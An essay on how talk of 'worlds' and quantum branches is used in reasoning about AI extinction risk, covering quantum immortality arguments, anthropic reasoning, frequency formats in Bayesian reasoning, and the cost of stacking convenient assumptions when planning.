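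Yudkowsky advised giving branches attention in proportion to their frequency. For a branch with a frequency below one in a trillion, he suggested that a person roll a ten-sided die until it shows a 9 twelve times in a row before spending a minute thinking about it. At one roll a second, this would take about 35,000 years on average. He compared terrible branches that nobody here can affect to the horrors of the twelfth century, which are also real but not our responsibility.

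### Is there special value in surviving somewhere?

Someone could accept all this and still want to guarantee that at least one branch survives. The commenter with the policy example suggested a comparison with the *Mona Lisa*: a perfect duplicate would be worth less than the original, so perhaps the first surviving branch is worth more than later ones. But the commenter also pointed out that if it is good in itself for a good thing to happen at all, it should be bad in itself for a catastrophe to happen at all, and splitting makes both more likely. The two needn't cancel, because a person may think that humanity's existence has a special value and that its absence from some branches is only a loss of that value there. The proposal's writer preferred the example of a family held hostage, where a person might care a little about saving at least one relative, in addition to caring about how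 many are saved.

Others might want a guarantee because they dislike risk. The philosopher Lara Buchak, quoted in *Inequality Penalty*, asked Carroll to imagine a hundred possible future Seans. He could give each of them a million dollars, or give 98 of them a million, one nothing and one $20 million. The second option averages $1.18 million, but Buchak thinks a person may reasonably prefer the first. In the policy example, such a person may prefer the quantum coin if she cares about the total across all branches, since it gives a certain 51% rather than a gamble between 2% and 100%. If she cares about what happens in her own branch, both coins expose her to the same 49% risk.

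Caring about equality can have the opposite effect. In Lit Hub's excerpt, Carroll imagines an experiment that will benefit everyone in the world either greatly or slightly, with equal chances. Someone who cares only about equality should accept it if there is one world, since everyone gets the same benefit either way. But they might refuse it if there are many worlds, because people in one branch would do better than people in the other. Carroll doesn't think inequality between people in different worlds should matter much.

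A guarantee that at least one branch survives would also suit someone who judges acts by how well her best-off future self fares. Kent lists such a person and sees nothing irrational in her. Price likewise thinks someone might reasonably play a lottery to ensure that one of his successors wins the jackpot, if the rest lose only the cost of a ticket.

With extinction, the losers may lose much more. Suppose one policy has a 30% chance of saving humanity in every branch and another has a 20% chance, and the two depend on separate settled facts. Choosing between them with a quantum coin would raise the chance that at least half of the weight survives from 30% to 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%, but it would lower each person's chance of survival from 30% to 25%. Everyone would face greater danger so that people could be more confident about branches they will never see, which is hard to justify to anyone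 who wants to live. When two policies are equally good, a quantum coin could reasonably break the tie, because it wouldn't lower anyone's chance of survival. But real policies are rarely equally good, and finding out which is better would help in every branch.

A person who mainly wants humanity to exist somewhere also has only a weak reason to work on AI safety, because humanity almost certainly does exist somewhere already. Cutting the risk from 90% to 10% would make that only slightly more certain.

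Yudkowsky's views on population raise a related problem. He thought many-worlds made average utilitarianism more attractive. So many people already exist in other branches, he argued, that nobody needs to create as many more as possible, and it is enough to make life as good as possible, on average, in the future branches one can affect. A reader objected that the average across all branches is just as fixed as the number of people, so the same argument would excuse someone from improving it. Yudkowsky answered that people's decisions affect the quality of life in their own future. They do, but they also affect how many people live in that future. If other branches are outside our responsibility, as the twelfth century is, it is hard to see why the people in them should make new lives here less valuable, or extinction here less bad.

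## Would our survival show that the risk had been small?

Our survival would be evidence that the risk had been small for anyone who didn't already know how large it was. Suppose humanity is alive in 2100. Of Carla's original credence of 0.2 in survival, 0.18 came from the possibility that alignment was easy. By ordinary reasoning, her credence that it was easy should now be 0.18/0.2, or 90%. Looking back, she should put humanity's chance of survival at about 81%, just as she would after news of survival in another branch. Ana was certain all along that the chance was 20%, so she should conclude only that people were lucky.

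Some people who accept many-worlds would disagree, because Carla could never have found herself in a branch where she had died. If branches with very low weight count, some branch almost certainly contained a living Carla, however hard alignment was. Quantum immortality is the claim that she should therefore expect to find herself alive after any danger. If that is right, she can't learn anything about the risk from being alive in 2100.

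### Tegmark's experiment

Everett reportedly believed that his theory guaranteed him immortality, though he never published the idea. Tegmark made it widely known in *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (1997), while looking for an experiment that could distinguish many-worlds from collapse theories. He imagined a gun that measures an electron-like particle each time someone pulls the trigger. The gun fires if the result is "down" and only clicks if it is "up", and the two results have equal weight. An experimenter who aims it at a sandbag hears a random mixture of bangs and clicks. She then stands in front of it for ten more rounds.

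If there is only one world, her chance of surviving is 1 in 1,024. Tegmark argued that if many-worlds is true, she is certain to hear ten clicks, because nobody hears anything in the branches where the gun fires. After hearing them, she could reject collapse with about 99.9% confidence. But she could never convince anyone else, because in branches with nearly all the weight, her assistant has watched her die.

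Tegmark did not think this made people immortal. The argument requires a quantum event to trigger a death too quick to notice, whereas he expected his own awareness to fade gradually with age. Jacques Mallah's *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'* quotes a comment in which Tegmark admitted that if the argument were flawless, he should expect to be "the oldest guy on the planet".

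### A digit of pi and seven coins

Turchin and Miller (2025) ask what should happen when someone believes both in quantum immortality and that AI will probably kill everyone. What should she expect to be the cause of her survival? Their essay *Quantum immortality* tests this with a simpler case. Before going to sleep, a woman guesses the tenth digit of pi, which she doesn't know. During the night, a machine tosses seven quantum coins. She survives if her guess is right, if all seven coins land heads, or both. Otherwise she dies in her sleep. (One reader calculated her chances as if she needed both, but either is enough.)

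She has a 0.1 chance of being right, in which case she always survives, and a 0.9 chance of being wrong, in which case she survives with probability 1/128. Her total chance of survival is 0.1 + 0.9/128, or about 0.107. By ordinary conditioning, if she wakes up, the probability that she guessed right is 0.1/0.107, or 93.4%. Another reader pointed out that repeating the experiment would confirm this. Out of 1,000 people, about 100 would guess right and about seven of the other 900 would get seven heads, so about 100 of the 107 survivors would have guessed right.

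Someone who thinks her survival is guaranteed can argue instead that waking up gives her no evidence about pi. If her guess is right, she wakes up in every branch. If it is wrong, she wakes up only in branches with 1/128 of the total weight, but she is still sure to find herself in one of them, since she can't find herself anywhere else. Because she was certain to wake up either way, her credence that she guessed right stays at 10%, and she should be about 90% confident that she survived only because of the coins.

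The two calculations rescale the survivors' weight at different points. Ordinary conditioning adds up the surviving weight across both possibilities about pi, then divides by the total. The other method scales the survivors up to 1 within each possibility, then averages. The order matters because the digit of pi is the same in every branch, while the coins land differently in different branches. Two variations show this. In one, a quantum device chooses her guess, so she guesses differently in different branches. In the other, seven unknown binary digits of some other number replace the coins, so the results are the same in every branch.

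| Guess | Coins | Right guess, by ordinary conditioning | Right guess, if survival is guaranteed wherever some branch allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | Branch | 93.4% | 10% |
| Branches | Branch | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| Settled | Settled | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| Branches | Settled | 93.4% | 99.3% |

When both branch, there is nothing to average over, so it doesn't matter when she rescales. When both are settled, she either survives in every branch or dies in every branch, so even a believer in quantum immortality learns something by waking up. In the last row, the guarantee favors the guess, because some branch always contains a right guess, while the coins usually fail in every branch.

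The third row also shows how fragile the believer's method is. Suppose the machine breaks down in branches with a weight of 10⁻³⁰, a fault that nobody would ever expect to see. There is then a survivor in some branch whatever the digits of pi are, so her credence that the guess was right falls from 93.4% to 10%. Under ordinary conditioning, the fault makes no noticeable difference.

Believers don't all use this method. According to the summary of *timeless quantum immortality*, an immortal person most likely lives in a universe where survival doesn't take much luck, which is closer to the 93.4% answer. Alexey Turchin also defended that answer to readers by imagining ten timelines, with the same person guessing a different digit in each. But then the guess varies between timelines, so he was answering the question in the second row of the table.

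### Was the danger overrated, or were we lucky?

Turchin and Miller use the same numbers for AI. Their believer thinks there is a 10% chance that she is wrong about the danger and a 1/128 chance that humanity gets extremely lucky. If she survives and conditions on her survival in the ordinary way, she should be 93.4% confident that she had overrated the danger. If her survival was guaranteed, she should be about 90% confident that she was right about the danger and luck saved her.

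They think the choice could matter in practice. Later generations may admire the people who warned about AI if humanity survives by luck, but will find them foolish if the danger was never real. An investor who can collect only if she survives would also want to know whether AI will be as powerful as the pessimists expect, since that affects what companies like Microsoft will be worth.

The comparison with pi is good but not exact. Whether alignment is hard is largely the same across branches, while wars, illnesses and accidents can differ. But some of the danger may also differ between branches, especially if they split early, which would narrow the gap between the two answers.

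A larger difference is that the woman in the bedroom needs only to wake up, whereas the question about AI is whether humanity survives. Even if quantum immortality were true, it would guarantee only that one observer continues. Suppose that if the danger is real, all of humanity survives in 1/128 of the weight, and in another 2/128 an AI kills everyone except her. If she then finds herself among billions of living people, she has evidence that the danger was overrated, because a guaranteed survivor in the dangerous case had only a one in three chance of company. Her credence that it was overrated should rise from 10% to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3), or 25%.

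### Can she predict pi by going to bed?

The paradox in Turchin and Miller's case concerns what the woman should believe before she falls asleep. If she is certain to wake up and knows she will then be 93% sure of her guess, it seems she should be 93% sure already, even though nobody can learn a digit of pi by setting up a deadly machine.

The problem disappears if survival isn't guaranteed. She then has a 10.7% chance of waking up, and if she does, her credence that she guessed right will be 93.4%. She wakes up in every case in which she guessed right. Multiplying 0.107 by 0.934 gives 0.1, which is her credence tonight.

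Miller and Turchin describe three other responses. She could give up estimating the probabilities, or accept that she can predict pi. The third is a "future anthropic shadow", in which events that will help her survive become more likely now. They suggest that a higher risk of war around Taiwan might be an example, because such a war would slow AI by cutting the supply of chips. They think this idea deserves serious attention because the other two are unsatisfactory, but they admit they haven't shown how it would work.

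One reader compared believing in quantum immortality to hearing from a genie that one will live forever. If a reliable genie told Carla this, she should become more confident that alignment is easy, or that a war will delay AI, because the genie's answer would depend on what was going to happen to her. But quantum immortality implies that she will survive whether alignment is easy or hard, so it can't be evidence for either. It also gives her no reason to expect a war. The war would come before any catastrophe, when she is still alive in branches with and without the war, so by the Born rule she should expect it in proportion to its weight. To expect it more than that, she would need a new rule that favors branches in which she will live longer.

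### Why most many-worlds theorists reject the guarantee

According to *Falsifiable Tests for Theories that Govern How an Individual's Conscious Experience Traverses Everett's "Many-Worlds" Multiverse* (2023), most modern discussions of quantum immortality reject it, including those by people who accept many-worlds. In *Why you don't want to get in the box with Schrödinger's cat*, Papineau answers the philosopher Peter Lewis, who had argued that under many-worlds, a person should join the cat for an hour despite a 50% chance of poison gas. Lewis reasoned that she had a 100% chance of emerging unharmed because only her surviving successors would experience anything.

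Papineau calls this "premature renormalization". Before the hour, half the weight of the woman's future contains her death. A survivor can later assign a probability of 1 to having survived, but that doesn't change the earlier weight. The woman also can't dismiss the fatal branches on the grounds that nobody experiences them. If a branch is valuable because it contains her future life, a branch without that life is worse.

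Mallah objects that the total amount of her consciousness falls. He imagines a vast universe without quantum effects, in which exact copies of a man play Russian roulette on many planets and half of them die. If the wounded took several minutes to bleed to death, everyone would agree that the game had gone badly for them and that their consciousness wouldn't jump into the survivors when they died. The survivors would be no different if the others died instantly, so dying faster can't save anyone.

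Carroll makes a simpler point in Lit Hub's excerpt. Even in a single universe, someone shot dead from behind without warning would not be around to mind, yet people object to the prospect while they are alive. They can object to losing their future in some branches for the same reason. He advises against trying the experiment.

All three show that the guarantee is much weaker than it sounds. Some branch contains a survivor, but it doesn't follow that the weight of the fatal branches passes to her. *The Future-Record Model of Everettian Probability* (Baxter 2026) applies this to evidence. If survival has weight p, the probability of survival given that one survives is trivially 1, but the probability to use when testing a theory is still p. Ordinary conditioning uses p in this way in the coin case, where p is 1 if the guess is right and 1/128 if it is wrong.

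### What defenders reply

The best recent defense of quantum immortality is O'Brien's *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* (2025). He separates the question of what will happen, which the Born rule answers, from the question of what a person should expect to experience. He argues that the second question is only about her successors, so branches where she has none are irrelevant to it. He thinks Papineau can't appeal to an objective 50% chance of death, because in many-worlds both outcomes occur and the dispute is about what their weights should mean to her. Wallace rejects quantum immortality but admits that he has no conclusive argument against it.

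O'Brien may be right that physics can't require a person to care about branches she won't experience. But this doesn't show that she should ignore their weight when she draws conclusions about pi or AI. Of all her possible successors who wake up and conclude that the guess was right, 93.4% by weight are correct.

He also argues that a survivor can use her survival as evidence for many-worlds. Papineau (2004) had rejected this idea in *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat*, which defends many-worlds against Lewis's criticism of how it handles probability. By O'Brien's account, Papineau holds that the survivor learns not only that someone survived but that she did, which is no more likely if there are many worlds. O'Brien answers that this makes sense only if she has some essential identity beyond her body and memories, because otherwise "she" means whoever survived. Many-worlds theorists such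 as Carroll reject essential identities, so they would have difficulty using Papineau's argument. Mallah avoids this difficulty by counting people. If 200 out of 10 billion people play one round at even odds, about 100 survive whether there is one world or many, so being one of them favors neither theory.

Turchin replies differently to the objection about falling weight, arguing in *Forever and Again* that merging timelines could make up for the loss. He also told readers that a person's weight already falls quickly through ordinary branching, so losing more should not worry her. But ordinary branching divides her weight among living successors without changing their total, whereas death reduces that total.

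Even O'Brien's argument would cover few AI disasters. He limits it to deaths that come with no delay, such as those from a change in the vacuum of space that spreads at the speed of light. An AI takeover might last days or years, so a person who has watched one begin has time to know that most of the weight in her branch leads to her death.

### What a survivor can conclude

Observing only from surviving branches causes a problem for anyone who estimates risk from the historical record. Any surviving observers will find that their civilization has never gone extinct, whether its risk of extinction was 1% or 50% per century. Bostrom called the resulting tendency to underestimate past risks an "anthropic shadow".

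Survival can still be evidence about risk. After ten centuries, the first civilization still exists with a probability of about 90%, and the second with a probability of about 0.1%. Someone who began with equal credence in the two risks, and whose civilization has survived that long, should now strongly favor the lower one. In *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?*, Baxter (2026) makes a related point about the origin of life. The fact that nobody could observe a lifeless world explains why we don't observe one, but it doesn't explain why there is life.

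Philosophers disagree about whether people should treat their own existence as evidence in this way. The dispute matters less for AI, because people alive today can state their credences before the danger and update them afterwards. A child born in 2090 would never have existed if humanity had died out in 2040, but she can ask Carla how large the risk seemed beforehand. It would be strange if they drew different conclusions from the same facts.

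Survivors who conclude that alignment was probably easy could still be wrong. If it was hard, survivors in the few branches where anyone lived will reason the same way, and nobody from the other branches can correct them.

Survivors can reduce this danger by looking at how they survived. Suppose a war or an accident stopped AI just in time in 80% of the surviving weight if alignment was hard, but in only 10% if it was easy. If Carla remembers such an event, her credence that alignment was easy should be about 53% instead of 90%, since 0.18 × 0.1 / (0.18 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53.

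## When does talk of worlds help, and when does it mislead?

If Carla survives and wants to work out how likely it is that alignment was easy, she can count imagined worlds instead of using decimals. Out of 1,000 worlds, alignment is easy in 200, and humanity survives in 180 of those. Alignment is hard in the other 800, and humanity survives in 20 of those. So alignment was easy in 180 of the 200 worlds with survivors, or 90%. She got the same answer by dividing probabilities, but many people find counting easier.

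### Counting patients

The best-known evidence for this is Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995). They gave 60 students at the University of Salzburg 15 problems like the following. A 40-year-old woman has a 1% chance of having breast cancer. If she has it, her mammogram has an 80% chance of being positive, and if she doesn't, a 9.6% chance. If her mammogram is positive, how likely is she to have cancer? The answer is 7.8%, but in an earlier study 95 out of 100 physicians put it between 70% and 80%.

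Other versions gave the same facts as counts. Out of every 1,000 women, 10 have cancer. Eight of those 10 test positive, and so do 95 of the 990 without cancer. The student only has to divide 8 by 103 (8 + 95). The students reasoned correctly 16% of the time with probabilities and 46% with counts. When the problems gave fewer numbers and required less calculation, the figures were 28% and 50%.

In a second study, replacing one woman's chances with percentages of a population ("1% of women") made no difference. The students benefited from whole numbers that all came from one group, with each smaller number visibly part of a larger one. "10% of worlds" is still a percentage, so a writer who wants this benefit would do better to say "100 worlds out of 1,000" and then divide up the 100.

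Counts do help on average, but less than those first results suggest. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, cite a meta-analysis in which counts raised correct answers from 4% to 24%. Adding a diagram helped about as much, raising the figures to 26% with probabilities and 47% with counts. Results vary a lot between experiments. In *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* (2021), 6% of answers were right with probabilities, 42% with counts and 60% with counts in a tree diagram. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, found that many people still fail partly because they turn the counts back into probabilities before calculating.

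### Events that happen only once

Nobody can count civilizations that have built advanced AI the way doctors can count patients. Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird (2014) draw a similar contrast between a unique event and a throw of a roulette ball, where people can infer the chance of red from earlier throws.

An imagined group can still help people reason about a single case. Neace, Michaud and colleagues (2008), in *Frequency formats, probability formats, or problem structure*, used a famous problem about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Many people judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When the question mentioned "100 women who are like Linda", 31% of students made this mistake with counts and 33% with probabilities. Without the 100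 women, the figures were 60% and 68%. In this experiment the stated group helped, and asking for counts instead of probabilities made no significant difference. (In another of their experiments, counts did better when students had to fill in "___ out of ___" themselves.)

The group may not even have to consist of things that could exist. *Another chance for good reasoning* (Pighin, Tentori and Girotto, 2017) reported that people answered problems about single events better when the problems were worded in "chances", such as 8 chances out of 100. The improvement didn't depend on reading the chances as frequencies. Other psychologists had objected that such chances are really just frequencies, and the argument continued in *(Yet) Another chance for good reasoning* (Brase, Pighin and Tentori, 2018).

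Counting imagined worlds therefore probably helps with arithmetic too, though none of these experiments tested the word "worlds". A doctor who has seen 100 cases among 1,000 patients has more evidence than one who has seen 1 among 10, but a forecaster who says "100 worlds out of 1,000" instead of "1 in 10" adds no evidence, because the worlds are imagined.

Changing the format of the question can also change the estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates how likely humanity is to go extinct by 2100, and their median answer was 5%. In a follow-up survey, the institute gave people examples of very unlikely events and asked for odds instead of a percentage. The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. Either change could be responsible. An employee of the institute, commenting on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, was surprised by the size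 of the effect. The employee thought it was probably smaller for experts, who had already formed careful views, and for practiced forecasters.

### Comparing plans case by case

Saying "In worlds where alignment is easy, this work is wasted" is a sound way to start comparing plans. Suppose a donor has a credence of 0.6 that alignment is easy and 0.4 that it is hard. She can pay for research that helps only if alignment is hard, or for better security at AI companies, which helps a little either way. The table gives her guesses about how many percentage points each option would add to humanity's chance of survival.

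| Plan | If alignment is easy (0.6) | If alignment is hard (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research for the hard case | 0 | 6 | 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 |
| Security at AI companies | 2 | 1 | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 |

The research is still the better choice even though it is wasted in 60% of the worlds she imagines. She also knows that it would stop being the better choice if her credence that alignment is hard fell below 2/7, or about 29%.

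This method works if the cases cover every possibility without overlapping and her choice doesn't affect which case is true. Her donation can't make alignment easy. But if the two cases were "advanced AI arrives before 2030" and "it arrives later", and one of the projects might speed up AI, she would need separate credences for each project.

She can also leave out any case in which both plans do equally well. If she thought humanity might die whatever she funded, ignoring that possibility wouldn't change which plan was better. She has to include the easy case, because security does better than research there.

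### Four convenient assumptions

Yudkowsky's 2022 essay about humanity's poor prospects considers someone with a clever scheme that probably won't work. This person argues for acting as if it will succeed, because everyone dies anyway if it fails. Yudkowsky answers that people rarely stop at one such assumption. They assume away each further unpleasant fact for the same reason, usually without keeping count. He writes that if the argument did justify risking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could only ever make one.

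Suppose someone bases her plans on four independent assumptions, each with a 50% chance of being true. The situation she is planning for has a 50% chance after the first assumption, 25% after the second, 12.5% after the third and 6.25% after the fourth. The final probability is higher if the assumptions tend to be true together. For example, it would be about 26% if each of the last three had an 80% chance given the ones before it.

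The rest of her credence matters because the scheme also has effects if any of the four assumptions is false. Suppose it adds 10 percentage points to humanity's chance of survival if all four are true, and otherwise subtracts one point by taking money and people from better work. On average it changes the chance by 0.0625 × 10 − 0.9375 × 1, or about −0.3 points, but someone who assumed all four would expect a gain of 10 points.

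Picturing worlds is unlikely to prevent this mistake. Even when given 100 women to imagine, about a third of the students in Neace and colleagues' experiment thought two things were more likely to be true together than one of them alone. Counts don't always beat percentages here either. *How general is the natural frequency effect* tested how well people could find the probability that two things are both true. Fenwick and colleagues report that percentages did better than counts in three of five formats, because those formats already displayed the combined probability.

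Within days of Yudkowsky's essay, another LessWrong writer replied with *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, an "out" is a draw that would let a losing player win. A player who is far behind should identify her outs and prepare for one, even an unlikely one. The writer thought this was the same strategy as Yudkowsky's but found his talk of dying with dignity demotivating. The writer also warned against betting on one unlikely scheme, and advised anyone without a real out to start looking for one.

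The writer distinguished convenient assumptions from things that must work for humanity to survive. Any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, so it is reasonable to work on one of them even if the others are unlikely. Suppose survival requires four independent things, each with a 50% chance. Work that raises one of them to 60% raises the chance of survival from 6.25% to 0.6 × 0.5³ = 7.5%, a gain of 1.25 points, but someone who assumed the other three would go right would think the gain was 10 points.

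Several readers objected that a card player knows what is in her deck, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. One worried that people who thought they had found the only out would ruin other outs without noticing. For example, someone might try a reckless scheme to delay AI because they had never considered that other people might find a safer way. Another reader said that even in a card game, one out may be that the next few turns go better than the player fears, in which case she should usually play sensibly rather than stake everything on one card. AI seems closer to that kind of game, so the advice is more useful for choosing which part of a plan to work on than for justifying a gamble.

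### When the worlds become physical

"10% of worlds" expresses a forecaster's credence in survival, though a reader who takes the worlds to be real branches may think it is a measurement. A good argument can raise that credence from 10% to 15% without changing any branch. A measured quantity also wouldn't fall by a factor of 750,000 because someone asked for odds. Even a true branch weight, measured from today, depends on what people do from now on, though the reader may think the 10% is beyond anyone's control.

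People who take talk of worlds physically can also draw comfort from it that the speaker never intended. The LessWrong participant who thought AI might kill everyone in every future branch wanted people to drop the idiom for this reason. The participant saw a decent chance that people very similar to us would survive in branches that split from ours centuries ago, but found this little consolation for the possibility of everyone here dying.

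Picturing physical worlds can also make people forget that some uncertainty is about facts that are already settled. Suppose five research projects each have a 50% chance of solving alignment. Someone who pictures each 50% as a separate split of the branches will calculate that at least one project succeeds in 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%, of branches. But if all five rely on the same unproven idea about how AI systems learn, and all succeed if it is true and fail if it is false, the chance that at least one succeeds is only 50%. She would also undervalue an experiment that tested the idea before anyone funded the projects, because she would think of its truth as a future coin flip, whose result nobody can find out in advance.

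### Five sentences restated

The third sentence below adapts a remark from *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, and the others are invented.

| Sentence | Restatement | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| "We survive in 10% of worlds." | "I am 10% confident that humanity will survive." | Credence |
| "In worlds where alignment is easy, this work is wasted." | "If alignment is easy, which I think is 60% likely, this work won't affect whether we survive." | Credence, and the effect of a plan in one case |
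| "In most worlds where we win, people found some outs and played to them." | "If humanity survives, I am more than 50% confident that people found a workable plan and followed it." | Credence, given survival |
| "Humanity makes it in 30% of timelines." | "Humanity survived in 3,000 of 10,000 runs of my model, and I made alignment hard in 60% of the runs." | Model output |
| "Some branches make it whatever we do." | "The surviving branches almost certainly have a total weight above zero, if very light ones count, but I don't know whether it is closer to 10⁻³⁰ or to 1." | Branch weight, and credence about it |

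The second and third sentences rarely need restating, because a reader can replace "in worlds where" with "if" and lose very little. The first is harmless between friends who both know it's a guess, but it is worth restating if someone will print the number, multiply it by another number, or compare it with a model's output. The fourth always needs at least the name of the model, since readers can't otherwise tell whether the writer ran one. The fifth needs the full restatement whenever someone draws hope from it.
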